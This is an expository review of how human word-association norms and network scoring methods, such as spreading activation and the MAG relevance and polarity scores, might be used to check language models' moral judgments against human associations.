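# Human word-association networks as independent checks on the moral judgments of language models

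## Language model moral judgments and human word-association data

Word association is among the oldest tasks in experimental psychology. A participant sees or hears a word, the cue, and answers with the first word it brings to mind, the response. Researchers collect responses to many cues from many people and count them to produce word-association norms. From these norms they can build an association network, a graph whose nodes are words and whose links are weighted by how many people gave one word in response to another. Psychologists have long used such data to study memory and word meaning, but using it to study moral judgment is recent. In *Moral Association Graph*, Ramezani and Xu (2024) noted that people respond to "cigarette" with "bad", "killer" and "gross" as well as "nicotine", and proposed using the share of moral words among the responses to measure how far people treat a thing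 as a moral matter.

Studies of this kind measure two quantities. *Moral relevance* is how strongly a concept is connected to morality, whether good or bad. *Moral polarity* is whether those connections lean towards good or bad. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "killing", which has high relevance and low polarity because people associate it with "wrong", "crime" and "evil". "Helping" has high polarity because people associate it with words like "good", "kind" and "nice".

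Large language models also produce moral judgments, on nearly anything a user types. A small network of human word associations might show where those judgments are idiosyncratic, meaning that they differ from what the relevant people would say. An idiosyncratic judgment isn't necessarily wrong, since the people may be wrong. The network is appealing largely because it is simple to use. Ramezani and Xu's score involves no training and no parameters, and anyone who doubts a score can look up the words that participants typed.

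### Why asking the model is not enough

*Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to distrust a language model's answers to direct questions about its moral views. Standard moral questionnaires have leaked into training data, so a model may be reproducing answers it was trained on, and small changes in wording change the answers. Respondents to one questionnaire item must agree or disagree that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do, and a model can pass this item by repeating the socially accepted answer.

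The wording of a question can also bias models' moral judgments systematically. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, documented a yes/no bias, in which a model often gives the same answer when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it. If it answers "no" to both, its verdict is unclear. A yes/no answer combines the verdict on the action, the word "yes" or "no", and that word's position in the printed list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately by reversing the question, swapping the printed order and, in further trials, replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment included 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 reasoning configurations.

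The arithmetic behind the separation is short. Let $p_+$ be how often a model endorses an action when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ how often it endorses the same action when "no" is the endorsing answer ("Do you oppose?"). Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

$z$ measures the model's stance, which moves both probabilities in the same direction, and $b$ measures its pull towards one answer word, which raises one probability and lowers the other. Each effect cancels out of the other measure. For example, a model that always answers "no" never endorses the action under the first question and always endorses it under the second, so $z = 0$ and $b = -1$.

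Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close to that. Its average contrast was −0.91, of which −0.70 followed the answer word and −0.21 the printed position, though Huang flags the estimate as resting on incomplete data. An evaluator who asked this model only "Do you approve?" would have concluded that it firmly opposed sacrificing one person for the greater good, but would have concluded that it supported the sacrifice after asking only "Do you oppose?" Some newer models had a less visible problem. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning effort, had a contrast of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary reversed-question check. Yet under neutral labels it leaned towards whichever option delivered the affirmative verdict, by +0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

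Huang also found a remedy, which was to have models state a decision in their own words and have a separate model transcribe it. Two families of transcribing model agreed on 99.3% of the cases they both scored, and the transcribed stances correlated with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas (median 0.87). The models therefore have fairly stable stances, which an evaluator can measure without human data. Taken alone, the yes/no bias is a reason to ask better questions. It bears on word networks more narrowly, because anyone who compares a network with a model's answer to a single yes/no question may be measuring the effect of the question rather than the model's stance.

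Better questions still don't compare a model's moral judgments with people's. Gemini 3 Flash ordered Huang's dilemmas differently from the rest of the panel and kept its ordering across the formats. This consistency is good evidence that the ordering reflects the model rather than the format, but it is no evidence that people would share it.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, tested how well models could estimate the average person's answers to a survey of moral values in each of 48 countries. The published version compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in other countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.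 They also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the gap between estimates and answers was widest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The gap persisted when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages.

The study tested how well models estimate other people's values, so a model could do badly on Moroccans' values and still give moral advice that most Moroccans would accept. The GPT versions it covered, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are several generations old, and its human sample was recruited online, which probably favours educated and well-connected people. Still, the models' errors leaned in a consistent direction, and detecting this required separately collected human data. Such a survey is expensive and yields ratings only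 for the statements it includes. The main English word-association norms drew on about as many people, some 90,000, and their responses describe over 12,000 words.

### From a hundred answers to a network

*The Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus*, a British set of word-association norms from around 1970, includes responses from 100 people to the cue "abandon". Forty wrote "leave", seven "ship", six "give up", five "baby", four "hope" and three "lost". Three other words, including "forsake", came from two people each, and 29 words, including "neglect", "mother" and "freedom", came from one person each. Most of the responses are synonyms or the ends of stock phrases, but "baby", "forsake" and "neglect" have moral overtones, even though nobody had asked about right and wrong.

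To turn such counts into a network, a researcher makes each word a node and draws an arrow from the cue to every response. The arrow from "abandon" to "leave" gets a weight of 40 or, as a share of all responses to the cue, 0.40. In general, if $n(c,r)$ people gave response $r$ to cue $c$, the weight is

$$w(c \to r) = \frac{n(c,r)}{\sum_{r'} n(c,r')}.$$

The network uses arrows because associations are often stronger in one direction than the other. In the norms Kent and Rosanoff published in *A Study of Association in Insanity* (1910), someone answered "mutton" with "table", but none of a thousand people answered "table" with "mutton". Some later methods ignore direction and treat each pair of words as having one link.

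A word-association network records a number for each link between words, but not how the words are related. "Abandon" is linked to "leave", which means roughly the same thing, to "ship", which completes a phrase, and to "hope", which is something one can abandon. Opposites can be linked as strongly as synonyms. Kent and Rosanoff's participants answered "joy" with "sorrow" 13.5% of the time and with "pleasure" 12.1% of the time.

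A table of cues and responses forms a network with paths longer than one step only when some responses have also served as cues. Xiang and colleagues give the example of "mother", which connects to "life" through "birth". Spreading-activation algorithms pass a score along such paths. Researchers commonly drop responses that never served as cues, since no arrows lead out of them. How much data this removes depends on the size of the norms. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of all responses in the main English set are themselves cues, compared with 67% in the smaller German set.

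### How researchers built the norms

Kent and Rosanoff, who worked at a New York state hospital, wanted a standard of normal association against which to recognise the unusual responses of psychiatric patients. They read a hundred words aloud to each of a thousand people and counted the responses. "Table" drew "chair" from 26.7% of people, and "justice" drew "right" from 15.7%. They chose to count responses because their attempt to classify them by type had failed. When the two of them sorted responses independently, they disagreed in 20 to 35% of cases. They used the counts to define an "individual reaction" as a response that nobody else in the thousand had given. These made up 6.8% of the answers from their normal participants and 26.8% of those from 247 patients.

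Kent and Rosanoff were already using word association to audit people, and they saw the method's main weakness, which is that a rare response need not be a disordered one. One participant answered "blossom" with a young woman's name, which made no sense until the participant explained that Blossom was the woman's nickname. A less obvious problem is that their standard, like any norm, describes only the people they chose to include. They left out seventeen records that they found peculiar, some from people with known eccentricities and some from people about whom they knew nothing. About half of the remaining thousand people worked in state hospitals for the insane.

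A list of a hundred unconnected cues could not make much of a network, so Kiss, Armstrong and colleagues built the Edinburgh norms from a starting set of common words, using the responses as new cues. They went through this cycle about three times and stopped at 8,400 cues because they had more responses than they could reuse. Their participants were mostly British undergraduates between 17 and 22, and 64% of them were men.

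The American counterpart, *The University of South Florida Free Association, Rhyme, and Word Fragment Norms* (Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber, 2004), took longer to compile. Collection began in 1973 and produced nearly three-quarters of a million responses from more than 6,000 people. Nelson and colleagues changed the usual instruction slightly, asking for the first word that was "meaningfully related or strongly associated" to the cue, which may discourage stray answers.

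Most of the research on moral judgments uses the English norms of the Small World of Words project (SWOW), an online study of volunteers. For each of 14 to 18 cue words, a participant types up to three responses. The second and third responses capture weaker associations that a single answer would miss. About half of the participants in the English study come from the United States, and many of the others come from Britain, Canada and Australia. The project now collects data in 20 languages with the same design, so a researcher could in principle build a separate moral benchmark for each of several language communities.

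| Norms | Period | Cues | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent and Rosanoff | published 1910 | 100 | 1,000 people per cue, one response each |
| Edinburgh | 1968–1971 | 8,400 | 100 people per cue, one response each |
| South Florida | from 1973 | 5,019 | about 150 people per cue, one response each |
| SWOW, English | 2011–2018 | over 12,000 | 100 people per cue, up to three responses each |

### Five moral foundations and two word lists

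To get moral scores from a network, researchers must first decide which words count as moral. They mostly rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral life to a handful of intuitive concerns. *Care* covers sympathy, compassion and nurturance; *fairness* covers rights and justice; *loyalty* covers patriotism and "us against them"; *authority* covers tradition and social order; and *sanctity*, or purity, includes moral disgust and the idea of the body as a temple. Each foundation has a virtue side and a vice side. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect persons, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which hold groups and institutions together. Some researchers now split fairness into equality and proportionality, so the 48-country survey measured six values, while the word lists have five.

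The Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) is a word list that experts compiled by hand. Xiang and colleagues count 2,041 words in its current version, and Ramezani and Xu derived a moral vocabulary of 1,705 words from the same version. For each foundation, a word scores +1 if it belongs to the virtue, −1 if it belongs to the vice and 0 if it is unrelated, so the scores do not capture degree. The choice of words depends on the judgment of a few specialists.

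For the Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), a crowd of annotators marked moral content in 2,995 news articles. The dictionary gives 3,270 words graded scores based on how likely each was to appear where annotators had seen a given moral foundation. Because the annotators judged news text rather than individual words, an ordinary word that reporters often use in stories about cruelty could score highly for care.

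The most relevant studies start the network with words from the MFD, whose moral value they take as given, and then test whether it reproduces the human scores in the eMFD. The English SWOW norms include 626 of the MFD's words and 2,186 of the eMFD's as cues. Using separate lists is sensible, but the lists are still related because both are based on the same five foundations. A moral concern outside those foundations would be missing from both the network's starting words and the test of its results.

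Researchers use Spearman's rank correlation to compare a network's scores with the eMFD's. It ranks the words by each set of scores and measures how closely the two rankings match. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Because the measure ignores the units of the scores, researchers can compare a share of responses with a rating from annotators.

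### What the network must do to serve as an auditor

From here on, an *independent auditor* means a check that tracks human judgment and does not share the errors of the model being checked. If a model severely condemns a practice but the network gives the word for it almost no moral score, the model's judgment may be idiosyncratic. The network may also be a poor guide to what people think, or the case may depend on details that no single word expresses. Agreement between the model and the network is reassuring only if they would not both have gone wrong in the same way.

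The network's scores have to agree with human moral ratings closely enough that a mismatch between the network and a language model is evidence about the model. Researchers usually measure this agreement by rank correlation with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), but they can also compare the scores with surveys of moral attitudes.

A word-association network can be used to check a moral judgment only if it has a score for the thing being judged. SWOW has "abortion" among its cues, but few cues longer than a word. This makes it hard to score Huang's dilemmas, which are short stories in which the answer depends on who will be harmed, by whom and for what purpose.

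A check on a language model should be independent of the model's errors. A second language model can judge any text that the first can, but it could make the same mistakes. Zewail and her colleagues tried Llama and Gemini models as well as GPT, and Mohammad Atari, one of the four researchers, told Dolan that different systems can reproduce the same distorted views of other groups. Agreement between two models about Morocco would therefore add little to the credibility of either. Human associations at least come from people's own answers, and volunteers gave most of the English ones before chatbots were in wide use. This doesn't establish that they are independent, because the models learned from text that similar people wrote. A network from mostly American, British, Canadian and Australian volunteers could also share the Western slant that the 48-country survey exposed, and might agree with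 the model about Moroccan values because of that slant.

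## How activation spreads through a word network

Most words in an association network have no direct link to an obviously moral word. To score them, a researcher needs a rule for passing scores from word to word. The usual rule comes from spreading activation, a theory of how people retrieve things from memory. In this theory, thinking of a concept activates its node in a mental network, and the activation spreads along links to other concepts, weakening as it goes.

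### From category hierarchies to spreading activation

The theory grew out of work on how long people take to confirm simple facts. In 1969 Collins and Quillian proposed that people store categories in a hierarchy and attach each fact at the highest level where it holds. In an example from Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic's *Semantic Memory Redux*, nobody needs to store the fact that Airedales breathe, because an Airedale is a dog, a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and animals breathe. This saves storage but slows retrieval, since anyone asked whether Airedales breathe must follow the links up to "animal". The model therefore predicts that people take longer to confirm a fact when more links separate its terms, and Collins and Quillian found this distance effect in reaction times.

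Other researchers often failed to find the distance effect. Familiar categories are a poor test of it, because people may have memorised some facts (that whales are mammals, for instance) and not need to work them out. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people invented categories. The effect appeared in only one of their four experiments, in which participants had learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. They concluded that people can retrieve facts by climbing a hierarchy but avoid doing so whenever possible. This is a problem for the hierarchy more than for the idea of linked concepts, and word-association networks have no hierarchy.

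Collins and Loftus presented the more flexible version in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975). They extended a theory Quillian had designed in the 1960s to show how a computer could hold human knowledge. In their version, a memory search begins with activation at two or more concepts and ends where the spreading activation meets. Citraro, Haim and colleagues summarise the theory in *SpreadPy* (2026), writing that activation weakens with distance and time and that a concept becomes accessible only when enough activation has accumulated there.

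Anderson (1983) added that a node with many links sends less activation down each one, which slows retrieval. This "fan effect" matters for any attempt to spread a general quality such as goodness through the network. Some researchers have imagined a "negativity" node linked to every unpleasant concept, but the review *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition* points out that so many links might leave each concept with too little activation to measure. A word like "bad", which people associate with many things, could have the same problem.

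### What priming experiments leave undecided

Most of the evidence for spreading activation comes from semantic priming. In the standard task, a participant sees one word, the prime, and then a string of letters, the target, and decides whether the target is a word. People recognise "tiger" faster after "lion" than after "radio". Spreading activation explains this easily. Reading "lion" activates its node, some of that activation spreads to "tiger", and "tiger" then needs less additional activation to be recognised.

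Ratcliff and McKoon (1988), in *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory*, explained the same result without spreading activation. On their account, the prime and the target combine into a single compound cue, which the reader matches against memory. Because "lion" and "tiger" are a familiar pair, the match is strong and the reader answers quickly. They ran two experiments, one on how many linked concepts priming can cross and one on how fast it fades as other items intervene. They reported that their theory fitted both sets of results better than spreading activation did.

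Priming across two links is the obvious way to test the theories against each other. "Lion" has little to do with "stripes" except through "tiger", so if "lion" speeds up responses to "stripes", activation may have travelled through "tiger". Balota and Lorch found this effect when people read targets aloud, but not when they judged whether targets were words. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, then found it in word judgments too. McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Spreading activation versus compound cue accounts of priming*, replied that the amount of priming depends on how familiar the prime and target are as a pair. In three experiments, they produced priming that free-association probabilities could not easily predict. This is a problem for networks built from association norms, because they use those probabilities as link weights.

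Later experiments haven't settled the matter. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Hayes and Bissett trained people to associate nonsense words from a list A with items from lists B and C. People then responded faster to B and C items that shared an A partner, although they had never seen the two together, so it is hard to see how such a pair could be familiar. But Jones found that priming through a middle word disappeared in a version of the task that rules out deliberate strategies, which suggests that people look for the connecting word after reading the other two.

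Timing doesn't fully separate the accounts either. People need roughly 300 milliseconds to form expectations about the target, so showing it sooner rules out guessing. But a participant who has identified the prime can still compare it with the target afterwards. According to Mangat and colleagues, only primes shown for less than about 50 milliseconds rule out every strategy, and priming appears in only some studies at those durations.

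Researchers also disagree about whether association alone can produce priming or whether the words must also be related in meaning. "Cat" and "dog" are strong associates, but cats and dogs also share fur, tails and four legs. Lucas's meta-analysis found no priming from association alone. Hutchison reviewed the same studies and found strong evidence for it, partly because he counted pairs that Lucas had treated as unassociated.

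A network's success at predicting priming is weak evidence that it reproduces the structure of human memory, because a network can predict priming even if no person supplied its links. In *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times* (2025), Kinney asked two Gemini 1.5 models which of 4,988 words were related, built 32 networks from the answers, and compared them with 423,889 human trials. For every network, people responded more slowly when the shortest path between prime and target was longer. The regression coefficient was 0.044 for the best-fitting network and 0.031 for the worst-fitting one.

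The dispute matters less for checking a language model than it does for psychology. An algorithm that passes scores along the links between words may produce useful scores even if activation doesn't spread through people's minds. The theory gives researchers a reason to try such an algorithm, but they still have to test the scores against human ratings.

### The propagation formula

The formula used for this comes from machine learning. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, wanted to label a large collection of items when they had labels for only a few, and took part of their inspiration from spreading-activation networks. Each item repeatedly passes its label information to its neighbours:

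$$F(t+1) = \alpha S F(t) + (1-\alpha)F(0).$$

$F(t)$ is the list of every word's score after $t$ rounds, and $F(0)$ is the list of starting scores. In a moral application such as Xiang and colleagues' global moral network, the seed words start at their assigned values and every other word starts at 0. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a word's new score comes from its neighbours. The remaining share, $1-\alpha$, comes from its starting score, so a share of each seed word's starting value is added again in every round.

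$S$ is the matrix of links after an adjustment for how well connected each word is. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between words $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the total weight of all the links at word $i$, then

$$S_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}.$$

The division weakens links between words that have many other links, much as in Anderson's fan effect. It also treats the two ends of a link alike, which is why the method is called symmetric, so a researcher must first merge the arrows between each pair of words into one link. No word links to itself, which stops it from reinforcing its own score.

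Repeating the update $t$ times gives

$$F(t) = (\alpha S)^t F(0) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(\alpha S)^k F(0).$$

The eigenvalues of $S$, which measure how far it can stretch a set of scores, all lie between −1 and 1. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the sum settles at a fixed value:

$$F^* = (1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}F(0),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A researcher can therefore compute the final scores in one step, without simulating the rounds.

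In this sum, each power of $S$ collects the routes of one length, and a route of $k$ steps gets the weight $(1-\alpha)\alpha^k$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore shifts weight toward longer routes. Under these weights, the average route is one step long at $\alpha = 0.5$, nine steps at 0.9 and 99 steps at 0.99, the value Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments.

They also showed that $F^*$ best balances two demands, that linked items have similar scores and that scores stay close to their starting values. The first demand suits the handwritten digits they tested the method on, since two similar images usually show the same digit. It suits words less well, because a positive score on "joy" would spread readily to its strong associate "sorrow". This distorts scores for moral polarity more than scores for moral relevance, because a virtue and the opposite vice are both moral matters.

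### A chain of three words

For example, suppose three words form a chain, A–B–C, with links of equal strength. A has a score of −1, and B and C have scores of 0. A and C have one link each and B has two, so both links in $S$ have the value $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first round gives A −0.5 and B −0.354, while C stays at 0 because nothing has reached it. In the second round B passes some of its score on, and C gets −0.125. The scores wobble for a few more rounds and then settle. Larger values of $\alpha$ lead to a different result:

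| $\alpha$ | A (seed) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.583 | −0.236 | −0.083 |
| 0.9 | −0.313 | −0.335 | −0.213 |
| 0.99 | −0.256 | −0.352 | −0.246 |

Long-range spreading gives C a score even though it has no direct link to the seed. At $\alpha = 0.5$ that score is a seventh of A's, and at 0.9 it is about two-thirds. A few hundred seed words in a large network can therefore provide scores for thousands of others, including words that nobody associated with a moral term.

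The drawback of a high $\alpha$ is that the scores depend less on which words were the seeds. Once $\alpha$ passes about 0.874, B has a stronger score than A, the only word known to be bad. If A were "murder", B "knife" and C "fork", the network would rank "knife" as worse than "murder", and at 0.99 "fork" would be nearly level with "murder". As $\alpha$ approaches 1, a word's score depends only on how well connected it is, so A and C would tie and nobody could tell from the scores which was the seed. The problem is worse in a connected network with both good and bad seeds, because almost any choice of seeds would give every word the same sign once $\alpha$ was close enough to 1.

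B overtakes A partly because of distance and partly because the symmetric adjustment favours words with many links, and B has twice as many as its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant in which each word takes a plain average of its neighbours' scores. With that variant, the chain's scores at $\alpha = 0.9$ are −0.313, −0.237 and −0.213, so the seed keeps the strongest score. Favouring well-connected items did little harm in their work, where they compared the scores of several labels for the same item and picked the highest. A moral ranking compares different words, so the advantage remains. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should show how it changes with $\alpha$ and with the adjustment.

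*spreadr*, a package for the R programming language that Siew (2019) describes for psychologists, uses a slightly different rule. Each word keeps a fixed share of its activation and divides the rest equally among its neighbours, and no new activation is added after the start. If words keep half, and A starts with 1 unit, the chain holds 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after one step and 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125 after two, so B already has the most. After ten steps, the number Siew took from earlier simulations, the values are almost exactly 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which are each word's share of the links. The starting point would affect the values for longer in a network of thousands of words, but the choice of when to stop serves the same purpose as $\alpha$ in the other formula. Siew calls the choice of parameter values "somewhat arbitrary" and advises checking that a result holds across a range of them.

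SpreadPy, the Python library that Citraro and colleagues introduced, can also spread activation across several layers of links at once, such as one for meaning and another for sound. They used it to distinguish students with high and low maths anxiety by their association networks, and to relate simulated activation to the errors that people with aphasia make when naming pictures. These studies show that the technique can detect psychological differences from the structure of a network, but none of them concerns moral judgment.

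### Evidence from similarity judgments

The best evidence that spreading improves on direct links comes from people's ratings of how similar or related two words are. The researchers who collected the English SWOW norms compared three ways of predicting these ratings from word associations. The simplest treats two words as similar if they draw the same responses in similar proportions. The second refines this by giving less weight to responses that people make to many different cues. The third also counts indirect paths, with less weight on longer ones, using a sum of the same form as the one above.

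The researchers tested the measures on seven sets of human ratings. With all three responses per person, the simplest measure correlated with the ratings at 0.64 and the spreading measure at 0.81. With the older and sparser Edinburgh norms, the figures were 0.46 and 0.73. Spreading is thus most useful when data are sparse, because indirect paths can stand in for associations that are missing because too few people were asked. Some of the improvement came from reweighting, which they included in the spreading measure to counter the influence of well-connected words. Still, the spreading measure never did worse than reweighting alone and usually did better.

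In an earlier comparison on largely the same ratings, the best association-based measure scored 0.82 and the best text-based one scored 0.69. The text-based models in that test date from 2016 or before, so the gap doesn't show how current language models would compare. The comparison is also somewhat circular, since producing an associate and rating a pair of words may draw on the same mental processes. That would be a flaw in a theory of how meaning works, but it matters much less for a measure meant to reflect what people think.

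These results support the network as a model of meaning, but they don't show that it can model morality. "Honest" and "dishonest" are closely related in meaning but opposite in moral value, so a measure could predict ratings of relatedness very well and still confuse the two. Most of the measures did worst on the one set of ratings for which researchers had told people to judge similarity and ignore mere relatedness. A measure of moral polarity would need to make a similar distinction, between words that are related and words that have the same moral value.

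## The case for a human word network as an outside yardstick

The simplest moral score counts how many of the direct responses to a cue are moral words, without spreading anything through the network. Ramezani and Xu introduced this method, the Moral Association Graph (MAG), at a conference in 2024 and published a longer journal version in 2025. They begin their argument for it with where moral judgments come from.

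### Quick intuitions and quick answers

According to Moral Foundations Theory, people often make moral judgments immediately, from intuition. People also give word associations quickly, "without context and without reflection" (*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, 2026). Ramezani and Xu infer that some of these associations record moral intuitions directly. Someone who answers "cigarette" with "gross" reveals a reaction that a psychologist would otherwise have to ask about.

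They also draw on research into moralization, the process by which a morally neutral thing becomes a moral issue. Psychologists have traced the moralization of smoking to health worries and disgust, and the moralization of eating meat to the thought of killing animals. If such thoughts turn something into a moral issue, they should show up in the first words people associate with it. This gives researchers a reason to expect the score to work before they test it. Ramezani and Xu complain that methods based on language models usually lack any such connection to psychology.

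The task is also useful to an auditor because it never mentions morality, so participants have little reason to give the approved answer. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites evidence that free associations correlate with stable implicit attitudes, which people may hold without stating them. However, a person's first reaction may differ from what they would endorse after some thought.

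Ramezani and Xu proposed their method for moral inference, which means estimating what people regard as a moral matter, rather than for auditing language models. They treated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as rival methods. Xiang and colleagues went further and compared a language model with the human network, by giving a Llama model the same cues that people had answered. Abramski and colleagues made a similar comparison for social biases, such as those about gender and religion. They point out that researchers often call a model's biases "human-like" without measuring the human ones. Measuring both can show whether a model's bias is stronger than people's, weaker or of another kind.

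Both of those projects compare a model's associations with people's. An auditor might instead compare the human network with what a model says when asked directly about morality. The nearest example is a side test by Ramezani and colleagues. They had GPT-4o estimate the moral relevance of 117 categories of concept, such as diseases and crimes, and compared its estimates with scores from human associations. The rank correlation was 0.565. Their own model reached 0.744, but they had trained it on scores from the same association norms, so the gap between the two figures is little evidence about GPT-4o. The 0.565 is more informative. It means that GPT-4o's ordering of the categories broadly resembled people's but differed in many places, and an auditor would start with those differences.

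Some evidence suggests that machine-made associations can't yet replace human ones. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built networks from human and model responses to three word lists, one based on Moral Foundations Theory. They used each network to predict independent ratings of how pleasant, arousing, dominant and concrete words are. The human associations gave the best predictions on all four. The three models were small (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku), and a current frontier model might do better.

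### Counting moral responses

Let $M$ be a list of moral words and $n(c,r)$ the number of people who gave response $r$ to cue $c$. The score is

$$\text{MAG}(c) = \frac{\sum_{r \in M} n(c,r)}{\sum_{r} n(c,r)},$$

the moral responses divided by all the responses. It measures moral relevance. Suppose that 100 people each give three responses to an invented cue, and that 9 of the 300 responses are morally positive words and 36 are morally negative ones. The cue's relevance is then 45/300, or 0.15.

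Tuning a method until it matches human ratings may make it fit the quirks of those ratings. Nobody can have done this with MAG, which is a plain proportion with no parameters to fit. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, chose the $\alpha$ for their global network by checking its results against some of the human ratings in the eMFD.

The researcher still has to choose the list $M$, and the choice can change the scores a good deal. In their later work, Ramezani and colleagues removed 13 words from the list, including "mother", "father", "child", "clean" and "order", because people often use them with no moral meaning. Xiang and colleagues kept "mother" and used it to illustrate how a moral score spreads. A cue like "nursery", which presumably reminds many people of mothers and children, could therefore score as moral under one list and not under the other.

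The scores also have a margin of error because they come from a sample of people. If the 300 responses in the example were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the relevance of 0.15 would run from about 0.11 to 0.19. The responses aren't quite independent, since each person gave three, so this range is only approximate. But it is wide enough that an auditor shouldn't put much weight on a difference between 0.15 and 0.17.

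### Scoring good against bad

MAG measures only relevance, so Ramezani and colleagues added a score for polarity. If a cue has $T$ responses, of which $P$ are morally positive and $N$ morally negative, then

$$\text{polarity}(c) = \frac{P-N}{2T} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

A cue with equal numbers of positive and negative responses scores 0.5. The invented cue scores $(9-36)/600 + 0.5 = 0.455$, which looks almost neutral even though four in five of its moral responses are negative.

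The reason is that the formula divides by all the responses and not only by the moral ones. $P-N$ can never be larger in size than the number of moral responses, so

$$\left|\text{polarity}(c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MAG}(c).$$

With a relevance of 0.15, the polarity has to lie between 0.425 and 0.575, whatever people think. Ramezani and colleagues write that a word whose moral responses are all positive scores 1 and a word whose moral responses are all negative scores 0, but their formula gives those values only if every single response is moral. Some other invented cues, each with 300 responses, show how the score behaves:

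| Positive responses | Negative responses | Relevance | Polarity | Positive share of moral responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 0.15 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 0 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | undefined |

The last two rows have the same polarity for different reasons. One cue draws many moral responses that cancel out, and the other draws none. The second case is common. Ramezani and colleagues found that 5,864 cues in the English SWOW norms have at least one moral response, so thousands of others have a polarity of exactly 0.5.

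The last column shows the alternative of dividing by the number of moral responses alone. This separates the direction of people's moral reactions from how many there are, but it is unreliable when there are few, since a single moral word among 300 responses would put a cue at one extreme or the other. The published formula keeps such cues near the middle, so an auditor who compares its polarity score with a model's verdict also has to check the relevance score. A polarity of 0.455 doesn't by itself mean that people are nearly indifferent, and a model that condemns the thing outright may agree with them.

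Sorting the moral words into good and bad also took some judgment. The MFD lists "war" as a virtue word because it belongs to the vocabulary of loyalty. Ramezani and colleagues corrected such cases with ratings of how pleasant people find each word, on a scale from 1 to 9. They moved virtue words rated below 4.5 to the negative side and vice words rated above 6 to the positive side. This moves "war" to the negative side, but it also lets pleasantness influence a score meant to measure morality.

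### Tracing a score to its responses

The strongest practical argument for MAG is that anyone can check a score by hand. Suppose the invented cue were "coal" and an auditor doubted its relevance of 0.15. If she found that 20 of the 36 negative responses were "dirt", she might reasonably conclude that people were thinking of soot rather than condemning anything. Removing those responses from the moral count lowers the relevance to 25/300, or about 0.08, and raises the polarity to 0.488. "Dirt" is in fact one of the 13 words that Ramezani and colleagues removed, and someone who disagreed with the removal could put it back and see what changed.

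A language model can also explain its moral ratings, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the rating. With MAG, the score is based entirely on the responses. Methods that spread scores through a whole network have less of this advantage than the direct count, because one word's score may combine contributions from hundreds of seed words along many routes.

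The responses don't explain themselves, though. If people answer "cigarette" with "wrong", the count records their disapproval and not their reason for it.

### Looking for the reasons

Ramezani and Xu try to infer people's reasons for a moral response from the other words they gave. For each cue, they build a small network of the responses, linking two responses if at least one participant gave both and weighting the link by the number of participants who did. Someone who answers "cigarette" with "wrong", "smell" and "nausea" adds a link between each pair of those words. If many people give similar answers, the links suggest that the disapproval is related to the smell.

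They then run a random walk that keeps returning to the moral words. The walk uses the propagation formula of Zhou and colleagues, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and a fixed vector $m$ in place of $F(0)$. The vector is zero except at the moral words, where each entry is proportional to the total weight of that word's links. Once the scores settle, the 25 highest-scoring words serve as keywords for why people might moralize the cue.

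Ramezani and Xu start the walk with higher values for words that have high MAG scores and say that this steers it, but the effect of the starting values shrinks in every round, so the settled scores depend only on the links, $m$, and $\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, which makes the average route one step long, so the keywords are mostly moral words and the words that people gave alongside them.

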